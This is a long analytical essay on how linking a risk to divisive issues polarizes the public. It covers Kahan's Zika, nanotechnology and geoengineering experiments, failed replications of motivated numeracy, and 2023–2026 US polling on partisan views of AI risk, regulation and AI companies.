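The Zika virus suited this purpose in the spring of 2016. It was spreading in Latin America, and infection during pregnancy could leave babies with abnormally small heads and brains. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys that year found no meaningful differences in Americans' views of Zika by ideology or religion. But advocates had begun to tie the virus to immigration and climate change. One commentator called it "the latest undocumented immigrant to hit our shores", and climate campaigners blamed warming for its spread.

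Kahan and colleagues surveyed 2,400 American adults between April 22 and May 11. They measured people's values with 12 statements. Six were about equality and authority, such as "Society as a whole has become too soft and feminine", and six were about personal freedom and the common good, such as "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives". The researchers focused on hierarchical individualists, who favor authority and individual initiative, and egalitarian communitarians, who favor equality and community. These two groups usually disagree about environmental risks.

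Each participant read one of three news stories about Zika, all of which described the birth defects and gave the same official advice about sex and pregnancy. The public health version added nothing else. The global warming version opened by adding Zika to a "litany of risks" that included coastal flooding and destructive hurricanes, and quoted a group called Save Our Planet. The immigration version had the same structure, but listed unemployment, crime and welfare costs, and quoted a group called Protect America's Borders.

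Participants then rated how much risk Zika posed to health in the United States and how concerned they were that it would spread to where they lived. The researchers combined the two answers into a score where 0 is roughly the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The table shows estimated scores for people with fairly strong values of each kind, so the differences across the whole public would be smaller.

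| Story | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Global warming | −0.49 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Immigration | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.22, in the opposite direction |

The global warming story widened the gap by 0.3 standard deviations, entirely because hierarchical individualists became less worried. Egalitarian communitarians were no more worried than after the public health version. Across the whole sample, concern was 0.12 standard deviations lower. Campaigners who made this link would therefore have lowered concern overall without raising it among the people most sympathetic to them.

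The immigration story reversed the order of the two groups, moving the same people in the opposite direction from the other story. Alarm can't explain the reversal, because both stories contained the same medical warning and a similar list of other dangers.

The evidence is weaker for political divisions than for cultural ones. Kahan and colleagues repeated the analysis with a scale that combined party and ideology. After the public health story, people one standard deviation to the left of average were 0.16 more worried than people equally far to the right. The global warming story increased this gap to 0.28, but a change that small could easily be due to chance. Only the immigration story clearly divided people by politics. It reversed the gap, so that people on the right were 0.30 more worried. Kahan and colleagues conclude that party and ideology are poorer measures than cultural values.

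Neither story changed support for policies to fight Zika, such as developing a vaccine. Most participants already supported such policies strongly, which left little room for differences to appear.

### Antagonistic memes and alarm

Kahan and colleagues wanted to explain why so few risks divide the public. If people judged every risk only by their values, far more risks should divide them. They argue that people with different values usually reach the same conclusions because every large group includes members who can recognize sound evidence, and the rest follow them. An antagonistic meme disrupts this process by turning a position on the risk into a sign of loyalty to the group.

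One person's opinion about a virus has almost no effect on its spread, but people who disagree with their friends about it can lose those friends' respect. Each person therefore has good reason to adopt the group's view, even though everyone is worse off if whole groups get the facts wrong.

Such a meme depends on contempt, but a warning about birth defects can be frightening without it. Kahan and colleagues found many real examples of these memes in the dispute over the HPV vaccine, including a liberal commentator's claim that Republicans had proved themselves "morons once again".

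The Zika experiment didn't isolate the effect of contempt, however. The passages that Kahan and colleagues quote from the global warming story don't ridicule anyone. The immigration story was harsh about immigrants, but not about Americans who disagreed with it. Both stories clearly linked Zika to an issue that already divided people. To isolate the effect of contempt, researchers would need to compare respectful and insulting versions of the same story.

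Each story also quoted an advocacy group whose politics were easy to guess, so participants may have been reacting to the source. Zaller's model would predict this even without antagonistic memes. Kahan and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt it, partly because the story's effect on factual beliefs was strongest among the people who understood science best. They would expect those people to rely least on who the source was.

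### Balanced information about nanotechnology

An earlier experiment seemed to divide people without using antagonistic memes or frightening language. In December 2006, Kahan, Braman and colleagues surveyed roughly 1,850 Americans about nanotechnology, which makes things on the scale of atoms and molecules (*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, 2008). More than 80 percent had heard little or nothing about it.

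About 1,500 participants read only a short definition. The other 350 also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and better treatments for disease, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then compared the risks with the benefits on a scale from 1 to 4, with higher scores being more favorable. The average was 2.66 without the extra information and 2.65 with it, but some groups moved in opposite directions.

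| Group | Definition only | Balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 |

The differences were much less dramatic than Kahan later suggested when he wrote that people who received the information "immediately splintered into highly polarized factions". The two cultural groups ended up about a quarter of a point apart. Liberals and conservatives switched places but were no further apart than before. A gap of 0.12 opened between Republicans and Democrats, but it was not statistically significant. The study also used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily.

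In two further experiments, the team varied who was speaking and which uses of nanotechnology people read about. *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, describes a study of fictional experts in which about 1,600 adults took part. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) reports that people tended to side with the expert who shared their values, whichever position that expert took. Groups with different values moved closer together when each group saw experts like themselves on both sides.

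The other experiment emphasized particular uses of nanotechnology. When participants read about consumer goods, people who admired commerce saw greater benefits and people who distrusted it saw greater risks. The pattern reversed when they read about monitoring pollution. The researchers also described dangers that nanotechnology could reduce, such as arsenic in groundwater and biological weapons. This made people more worried about nanotechnology, apparently because their anxiety about the other dangers spread to it. A message can therefore make people fear a technology even when it presents that technology as the remedy, but the researchers describe this as an overall increase in worry, which does not necessarily divide people.

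Kahan and Rejeski thought that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and genetically modified food, though they didn't consider this inevitable. It hasn't gone down that path. Kahan and colleagues observed in their paper on Zika that no sizable American group was "up in arms" about nanotechnology in consumer products, and Drummond and Fischhoff found that political identity didn't predict views on it. An experiment can thus produce a small divide over a new technology even though no such divide develops outside the laboratory, perhaps because no prominent leader takes a side.

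### Two remedies for the same climate forecast

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, tested whether geoengineering, a relatively unfamiliar remedy, would change how people judged evidence about climate change. They recruited about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Everyone read the same article, which combined real scientific papers. It warned that planned limits on emissions would not prevent catastrophe, that large regions would suffer droughts comparable to the 1930s Dust Bowl, and that the danger would last more than 1,000 years even if emissions stopped at once.

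Participants read a news story before the article. In one version, scientists demanded stricter limits on carbon dioxide. In another, they called for investment in geoengineering (large-scale technology to counteract warming, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air). A control group read about a town's rules for funding traffic lights.

Readers of the geoengineering story disagreed less about the article than readers of the story about stricter limits did. Hierarchical individualists rated the science as more valid by 0.17 standard deviations, and egalitarian communitarians rated it as less valid by 0.20. So more than half of the convergence came from greater skepticism among people who usually accept climate science.

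People who read about geoengineering were about as divided over the article as the control group, who read about traffic lights, so reading about geoengineering didn't reduce the division. In the American sample, the demand for stricter limits increased it. The gap in beliefs about the danger of climate change didn't differ significantly between the three versions.

The article was equally alarming for everyone, so the stories people read first must account for the difference in how they judged it. This fits solution aversion, although the stories also had different pictures. The one about stricter limits showed smokestacks and a "SAVE THE CLIMATE" banner, which may have reminded readers of environmental activists. Readers of the geoengineering story were slightly more concerned about the climate than the control group, by 0.13 standard deviations, so there was no sign of the complacency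 that some scientists had feared a technological remedy would cause.

### What later studies failed to reproduce

Kahan claims that people who are better at reasoning become more polarized because they use their skill to defend their group's beliefs. In the Zika experiment, participants one standard deviation above average in science comprehension were 27 points more likely to believe, wrongly, that Europe had a Zika outbreak when fear of Zika suited their values than when it didn't. For participants with average scores, it made little difference whether the fear suited their values. Kahan and colleagues called this kind of reasoning the "most compelling proof" in the study. But when they included science comprehension in this way, their statistical model explained 32 percent of the variation in such errors, up from 31.

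The best-known evidence for the claim comes from *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, in which people interpreted a table of results that was easy to misread. Suppose, for example, that crime fell in 200 of 300 cities that banned concealed handguns, and in 100 of 120 cities that didn't. The ban looks successful if you compare 200 with 100, but crime fell in only 67 percent of the cities with a ban, compared with 83 percent of the others. In the original study, people who were good with numbers did much better than others when the table was about a treatment for skin rashes. When the same figures were about gun control, the answers split along political lines, most of all among people who were good with numbers.

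Later researchers have not found that pattern. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested for it on five contentious issues with a large, nationally representative American sample. Participants were more accurate when the right answer suited their politics, but those who were better with numbers were more accurate whether or not it did. According to *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) also did not find extra polarization among people who were better with numbers.

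European results are similar. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, asked 746 Western Europeans about immigration policy. They found that participants favored answers that fit their views, but did not find greater polarization among those who were better with numbers. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* also found biased reasoning, but its evidence on whether numerical ability made the bias worse was inconclusive.

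These studies therefore support the basic bias but not the claim that skill makes it worse. They used a different task from the Zika experiment, so they don't directly refute its result, but they weaken Kahan's argument against the simpler explanation that participants reacted to the source of the story. They are consistent with the surveys in which educated partisans disagree most about climate change, since party cues can explain that pattern.

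Evidence also weighs against another prediction of cultural cognition. If people credit only scientists who seem to share their values, telling the public about a scientific consensus should polarize it further. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017), in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, dispute this with evidence from a large replication. The 27-country test of climate messages later found larger effects among people on the right, the opposite of what the prediction implies.

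### Do the scales measure culture or politics?

Kahan's scales for measuring values replaced an older set of four. *The role of cultural worldviews in predicating gambling risk perception and behavior* explains that a person could score high on all four old scales, or low on all four, and so be impossible to classify. Kahan's two scales give each person one position on hierarchy and one on individualism.

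Critics object that it is unclear what these positions represent. *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* describes the complaint that cultural cognition confuses culture with values, worldviews and political ideology. The wording of the scales gives this some support. One item is "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country", which many Americans would recognize as a conservative opinion. If the scales partly measure politics, we should expect them to predict views on politically divisive risks.

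Defenders can reply that the scales predict more than politics does. *Public perceptions of climate tipping points* says they explain views on many risks better than education, income, personality or ideology. The global warming story's effect on worry about Zika also showed up when people were compared by their scores on the scales, but not by party or ideology. But this defense makes the experiments less relevant to partisan sorting, because the more the scales differ from party, the less a division between cultural groups shows about Republicans and Democrats.

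### Bias or different starting beliefs

People's estimates of a risk can also diverge without any bias, if they start with different beliefs. Suppose two people learn that Zika has a 50 percent chance of reaching their state if the climate is warming and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. One is 90 percent sure the climate is warming, and the other is 10 percent sure. The first should put the chance of Zika arriving at 47 percent (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20), and the second should put it at 23 percent. If both had guessed 35 percent before they learned of the link, the same information would move their estimates 12 points in opposite directions.

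The global warming story made hierarchical individualists less worried about Zika, perhaps because they doubted global warming and so thought a danger that depended on it was less likely. They may also have distrusted an environmental group's motives for publicizing the danger. Both inferences would be reasonable given what they already believed, even if those beliefs were mistaken.

Stagnaro and colleagues provide some evidence that bias exists as well. Their participants read tables more accurately when the result suited their politics, even after the researchers accounted for prior beliefs. It is still unclear how much of the Zika result reflects bias, because assessing a forecast about a new disease requires judgment about whom to believe, unlike reading a table with a correct answer.

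A campaigner's best response depends on why people doubt the risk. If doubters are making a reasonable inference from their view of global warming, the campaigner could omit the link to global warming or provide better evidence for it. If they are protecting their standing among friends, more evidence may not help, and someone from their own group might be more persuasive.

### From one news story to a campaign

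Kahan and colleagues expect that repeated exposure to stories like those in the Zika experiment would eventually divide people over policy too, as news coverage and conversation amplified the message. That is possible, but people outside the laboratory also hear competing messages from doctors and health agencies. Advocates had been tying Zika to immigration and global warming since early 2016, but Kahan and colleagues still saw no meaningful division in the surveys when they wrote their paper. They point out that such messages were not yet central to news about the virus.

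Kahan and Rejeski were similarly cautious about nanotechnology. Their studies were too remote from actual research to justify specific advice, so they recommended field experiments with real applications, data and experts. In the Zika paper, Kahan and colleagues advise public health officials to reach people before advocates connect a new risk to an existing dispute, because settled feelings are harder to change.

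The best-supported finding in this research is that people can react differently to the same frightening facts depending on the cause or remedy presented with them. The Zika and geoengineering experiments both support this, with effects of a few tenths of a standard deviation between cultural groups. The evidence that contempt causes the split is much weaker, because neither experiment varied contempt by itself. None of these experiments followed people long enough to show that a brief reaction can become a lasting difference between the parties.

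## What polls and experiments show about AI risk beliefs by party

Artificial intelligence may matter enough to American voters for the parties to fight over it, which nanotechnology never did. In December 2025, 7 percent of Americans put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on. By October 2026, 21 percent did, about the same as for crime or taxes, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the progressive polling group Navigator Research. Inflation and the cost of living still led with 61 percent.

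Polls about AI measure at least five opinions that are easy to confuse: general concern about AI, belief that it could cause a catastrophe, support for regulating it, trust in the companies that build it, and approval of how politicians are handling it. These opinions don't have to go together. For example, someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may still oppose slowing down, for fear that China would build the same systems first, while someone who thinks extinction is science fiction may want strict rules to protect jobs.

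The next table gives one measure of each. The figures on concern come from Pew surveys reported in Anderson and Bishop (2025), *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Those on catastrophe are from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which compares liberals and conservatives instead of the parties. The figures on regulation are from Navigator, and those on companies are from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The last row is from *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of likely voters.

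| Opinion | Earlier: Democrats, Republicans (%) | Latest: Democrats, Republicans (%) | More common among |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 46, 59 (2023) | 51, 50 (2025) | Republicans by 13, then Democrats by 1 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (liberals, conservatives) | 42, 45 (2023) | 61, 44 (2026) | Conservatives by 3, then liberals by 17 |
| Want more regulation of AI | – | 74, 61 (2026) | Democrats by 13 |
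| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59, 60 (2024) | 65, 53 (2026) | Republicans by 1, then Democrats by 12 |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | – | 86, 18 (2026) | Democrats by 68 |

Wherever earlier figures exist, Republicans or conservatives were at least as worried as Democrats or liberals. They are now less worried on most of these questions, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question.

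### Republicans used to be the more worried party

Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In 2021, 31 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats then and remained so until 2025. The gap closed between 2023 and June 2025, mostly because Republican concern fell by 9 points, while Democratic concern rose by 5. Among all adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited in June 2026, up only 2 points from a year earlier.

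The parties still looked alike on AI risk in October 2025. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a survey of 2,519 adults that month, 49 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans thought AI would be mostly or very risky for society.

In 2026 polls, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans. In June, 61 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited, according to *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors stricter rules. In Navigator's October survey, 46 percent of Democrats and 34 percent of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful. The gap was wider in an AP-NORC poll of September 24 to 28, in which 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults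 think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 1,066 Democrats and 669 Republicans, counting independents who lean toward a party, so the margin of error on that 22-point gap is about 6 points.

The 2-point gap in October 2025 and the 22-point gap in September 2026 come from different questions, so they don't show that the gap grew by 20 points. A person can call AI risky without favoring any response, but calling its development too fast implies that someone should slow it down, which President Trump had publicly opposed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Republican from Albuquerque who had "all the normal concerns" about AI but said "the speed doesn't really bother me". Still, three pollsters asking three different questions all found more worry among Democrats, so a modest gap has probably opened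 since 2025.

How often people use AI divides them more than party does. In Navigator's poll, 26 percent of frequent AI users said they were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 58 percent of people who seldom or never use it. Age also matters, but the direction varies by poll. Eom and colleagues found that 57 percent of people aged 18 to 25 thought AI mostly or very risky for society, compared with 44 percent of those 65 and over, and AP-NORC also found more concern among the young. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, concern instead rose with age, from 41 percent of voters under 35 to 73 percent of those 65 and over. This result may differ because the institute recruited people through opt-in web panels, where careless answers are common.

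Axios, which publishes an annual survey with the Harris Poll, suggests that Democrats have grown more negative about AI partly because younger voters lean left and fear for entry-level jobs. Age can explain only a little of the gap between the parties. If people under 30 made up 25 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans, and were 15 points more likely to be worried than everyone else, age would account for 1.5 points of the gap.

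### The parties changed places after the 2024 election

Daily polling can date the change more closely. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey in which 11 Americans a day have rated, since April 2024, how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, paid for it personally. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered on a seven-point scale, which Jones scored from −3 to 3.

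Average support was 0.99 in the first 30 days and 0.46 in the last 30. Republicans' average support rose above Democrats' in December 2024, the month after Trump won the presidential election, and has stayed higher since. Support in the whole sample was still rising then, by about 0.4 points a year, and began to fall only around April 2025. Republicans therefore overtook Democrats while the public was growing more favorable to AI, when one would not expect frightening warnings to divide the parties.

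The dates are approximate because eleven people a day is about 330 a month, or perhaps a hundred in each party group. The true crossing could have come a month or two earlier or later. Jones recruited people from an online research platform whose members don't perfectly represent the country, and calls the analysis of the April 2025 turning point speculative. The averages would also look the same if warnings had worried Democrats while something else reassured Republicans.

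Jones suggests that people may be more willing to support a powerful technology when their own party is in government. Pew's figures on trust in regulators fit this idea well. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, the figures were 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats. The reversal had already happened by March 2025, two months after Trump took office. In responses to a similar question reported by Anderson and Bishop, 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI. More Democrats, 54 percent, trusted the European Union to do so.

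A new president would explain why Democrats lost confidence in their government while Republicans gained it, but nothing about AI itself would. Johnson found the reverse pattern for environmental spending, where Republicans became more worried about government when a Democrat became president. If Jones is right, some of the gap on AI should shrink or reverse the next time a Democrat wins the presidency.

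### Fear of extinction grew among liberals

Since 2023, the share of conservatives who worry about AI ending humanity has fallen by 1 point in YouGov's polling, while the share of liberals has risen by 19. If the two groups were equal in size, worry across both would have risen from about 44 to about 53 percent. Belief in catastrophe is the opinion that alarmist advocates try hardest to change, so if years of their messages had driven conservatives away, worry among conservatives should have fallen by more.

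This is still sorting, but it happened because liberals grew more afraid, much as the gap on global warming widened between 2001 and 2008 mainly because Democrats grew more certain. Two readings three years apart can't show why liberals changed. They may have found the warnings more believable or come to fear a technology that Trump had embraced. Comparing liberals with conservatives also leaves out moderates, so it overstates the difference between the parties if both include many moderates.

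Some polls show widespread concern among the public as a whole that AI could threaten humanity, but they don't show that most people think this is likely. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63 percent said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that in the same month 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, though only 38 percent were very concerned. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 100 can honestly say that it is a real possibility and that it is concerning. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

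Warnings about AI were all over the news that September, and Navigator's figures suggest that they made AI more important to voters. The share who named it as a priority rose from 11 percent in August to 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. Opinions about AI itself moved much less. Fifty-three percent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In mid-September, 64 percent of likely voters thought the government needed to regulate AI, compared with 61 percent in March, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*.

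These before-and-after figures cover the whole public, so they could mask opposite shifts in the two parties, like those over global warming in the autumn of 1997. Navigator's rising numbers also don't show which voters had begun to care. A burst of alarm did not transform opinion about AI within a few weeks, but whether it widened the partisan gap is unknown.

### Regulation is popular until it has a price

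Majorities in both parties want more regulation. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on October 5 found that most voters want new rules for AI, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), gives the results by party, with 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supporting stricter regulation. Navigator also found 61 percent support among Republicans, so the two polls differ only in their figures for Democrats.

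The AI Policy Institute found much smaller gaps in June. Among Democrats, 88 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, as did 83 percent of Republicans. The parties were 1 point apart on whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support some measures, including export controls (72 to 61 percent) and national-security testing of the most capable models (65 to 56 percent).

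The institute calls partisan differences "negligible", which is fair for the questions it asked. But people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and an off switch is hard to oppose when nobody mentions its drawbacks. In the institute's main question about mandatory standards, the alternative was no regulation, with users bearing all the responsibility for illegal activity, which is unattractive to voters of either party. The survey also preceded September's warnings and political arguments, so the wider gaps in October might reflect a real change as well as different wording.

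Some questions did mention a drawback. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. With support that high, the parties can't be completely divided on this. If a third of the adults were Republicans, and everyone who didn't support the standards was a Republican, 58 percent of Republicans would still have supported them.

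The parties differ more when slowing AI could mean falling behind China. Goddard quotes Politico's finding that Americans were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk losing the lead, and that Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping it. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to call keeping AI under human control and protecting workers highly important goals for the government. Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with countries like China, and less about the environment.

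Restrictions on data centers also divide the parties more than regulation in general. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans wanted to limit data center construction, a gap of 26 points, compared with 19 on stricter regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 63 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans would rather ban local data centers than allow them with no rules for AI. Yet Republicans also opposed a data center in their own community, by 52 to 18 percent, in UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026). Even Trump's strongest supporters opposed one by 42 to 25 percent.

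This looks like only the beginning of solution aversion. Republicans are less willing to pay for some remedies, and data centers use a great deal of power and water, which brings in the existing divide over the environment. Solution aversion in Campbell and Kay's sense would also lead Republicans to doubt the danger itself. YouGov's steady figure for conservatives suggests that this hasn't happened so far. The best evidence that it has is Republicans' falling concern in Pew's surveys, but most of that fall came before slowing AI down was a prominent proposal.

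### Trust in AI companies

Pew's results on confidence in companies show partisan sorting without a general rise in alarm. In both 2024 and 2026, 59 percent of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Over that period, distrust rose by 6 percentage points among Democrats and fell by 7 among Republicans.

The Axios Harris poll shows the same change for individual companies. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in the poll published in May 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. John Gerzema, the head of the Harris Poll, says big technology companies had looked more progressive for a decade but that nearly all the AI firms have now "shifted to the right".

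The exception is Anthropic, which had a gap of 1 point and ranked 15th of the 100 companies, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Earlier in the year Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Because Republicans now rate most AI companies much higher than Democrats do, the small gap doesn't show that Republicans ignored the dispute. It may have lowered Republicans' opinion of Anthropic or raised Democrats' opinion, and either would leave the two parties about level.

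The companies' relations with Trump seem to explain the split over companies better than fear of AI does. It is hard to see why people who feared AI would make an exception for a company that builds the same technology. Still, neither party's voters are fond of the industry. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none.

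### Voters don't know which party to trust on AI

Polls in September 2026 gave conflicting results about which party voters preferred on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans led by 42 to 40 percent. AI was the only issue in the poll on which they led. A week later, Rasmussen Reports described Democrats as having "a significant advantage". At the end of the month, Democrats led by 42 to 29 percent in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) and by 23 to 21 percent in the AP-NORC poll.

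A Republican lead of 2 points is within the margin of error, so the Times/Siena poll is effectively a tie. Opinion may also have moved during the month. The Times and Siena published their poll on September 15, and Rasmussen interviewed 1,074 likely voters between September 16 and 20, after several more days of news about AI.

The polls differ most in how many people picked a party. In the Times/Siena poll 82 percent did, and in Quinnipiac's 71 percent. In AP-NORC's only 44 percent did, because 39 percent said they trusted neither party and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Many people who name a party when a pollster presses them evidently have no real preference, so small changes in the question can produce a lead for either side. Among the seven issues in Quinnipiac's poll, AI had the largest share of voters who saw no difference between the parties or gave no opinion, at 29 percent,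 compared with 10 percent for the economy.

Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party would handle AI better, and that about three in ten in each party trusted neither. If these voters are unsure what each party wants, Zaller's model would help explain why the gap on regulation is still moderate. As with GM food, some of the apparent agreement may also come from people who have never thought much about AI.

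Opinion of Trump's record on AI is clearer and mostly negative. In the AP-NORC poll, 31 percent approved of it and 67 percent disapproved. In the UMass poll, 57 percent thought he had handled AI poorly, 7 points more than in March, and 23 percent thought he had handled it well. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57 percent of voters thought his administration wasn't taking the risks of AI seriously enough, as did a third of Republicans, and 54 percent of voters thought the same of Congress.

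### One survey with a small gap and a very large one

The same responses to the survey in *Trump and AI* can support opposite conclusions about partisanship. The survey covered 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, 2026. The document does not name the pollster. The survey's method resembles the AI Policy Institute's, including the use of web panels and the lower weight for people who failed an attention check, but that is not enough to identify the pollster.

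One of the survey's four questions was "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?", and the possible answers were safety, innovation and "not sure". The other three were about Trump's performance as president, his handling of AI policy, and whether he prioritizes safety or innovation.

| Answer | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts safety first | 80 | 73 | 7 |
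| Thinks Trump puts innovation first | 63 | 42 | 21 |
| Approves of Trump's AI policy | 4 | 40 | 36 |
| Disapproves of Trump's AI policy | 86 | 18 | 68 |
| Not sure about Trump's AI policy | 10 | 42 | 32 |
| Approves of Trump's performance as president | 4 | 77 | 73 |

The first row is about AI and the fourth is largely about Trump, so a reporter could quote either accurately and reach opposite conclusions. With only the first row, the reporter could write that Americans of both parties agree on AI safety. There may be no difference at all between the parties on that question, because the margin of error on the 7-point gap is roughly 8 points if each party had about 340 members in the sample. With the fourth row, the reporter could write that AI has become as partisan as almost anything else in American politics.

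The partisan gap on Trump's AI policy is 36 points when measured by approval and 68 points when measured by disapproval, because so many Republicans are unsure. Among Republicans, 40 percent approve of his AI policy, while 77 percent approve of his presidency. But they are no more likely to disapprove of his AI policy (18 percent) than of his presidency (23 percent).

Many Republicans may not have noticed any conflict between Trump's priorities and their own. In the poll, 73 percent of Republicans put safety first and 42 percent thought Trump put innovation first. Those shares add up to 115 percent, so between 15 and 42 percent of Republicans must have done both. At least 13 percent put safety first and also approved of his policy. The published totals can't narrow these ranges, but they show that Republicans who prefer safety don't necessarily oppose the president.

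If Republicans who are unsure divide in the same proportions as those with an opinion, about 69 percent of the party will approve of Trump's AI policy, and the gap in approval will grow from 36 points to about 65. That could happen without anyone changing their mind about the risks of AI. It matters more whether the 73 percent still want safety. People who approve of a president's policy may adopt his reasons for it, which would widen the gap on safety too. Or they may keep wanting safety and assume that he is providing it, as 28 percent of Republicans already did.

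The safety question is also easy to agree with, because "safety" sounds good to nearly everybody and the question included no tradeoffs or details about enforcement. When Politico's respondents had to weigh safety against the lead over China, Trump's voters stood out. Polls about values alone usually find more agreement than polls about a bill, since a bill has sponsors and opponents.

### Experiments with AI warnings

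In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present problems such as biased systems. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, showing people news headlines that depicted AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits.

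Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction, which fits Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans fear people misusing AI than AI acting on its own.

Alarming headlines about AI seem to raise the intended concern, as fear appeals usually do. This counts against the idea that such warnings backfire on the average reader, but it doesn't show whether they divide the parties. The experiments also varied the story but not the speaker's party, even though Trump's endorsement of a COVID-19 vaccine showed that the speaker alone can divide people.

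A trial of calm and frightening AI warnings from Republican and Democratic politicians would need four versions, each shown to respondents from both parties. If opinion is evenly divided and the eight resulting groups are equal in size, about 6,000 people are enough to measure the effect of tone on the gap between Republican and Democratic respondents to within 5 percentage points. Measuring how much that effect depends on the politician's party, with the same precision, takes about 25,000.

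## Who warns about AI, who opposes them and how the parties are lining up

In late 2026, progressive and conservative groups were warning about AI together, and opponents of strict rules were funding candidates from both parties. Many voters still don't know which party they trust on AI, so their views may come to depend on who brings them the warnings and how their own leaders respond.

### The people who carry the warning

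The warning that AI could kill everyone started with a small group of researchers and writers, many of them in the San Francisco Bay Area. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that he expected every human being to die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions. For years, people in the field talked to executives and officials and avoided the public. According to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. They had some reason to, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on the dangers of superintelligence partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

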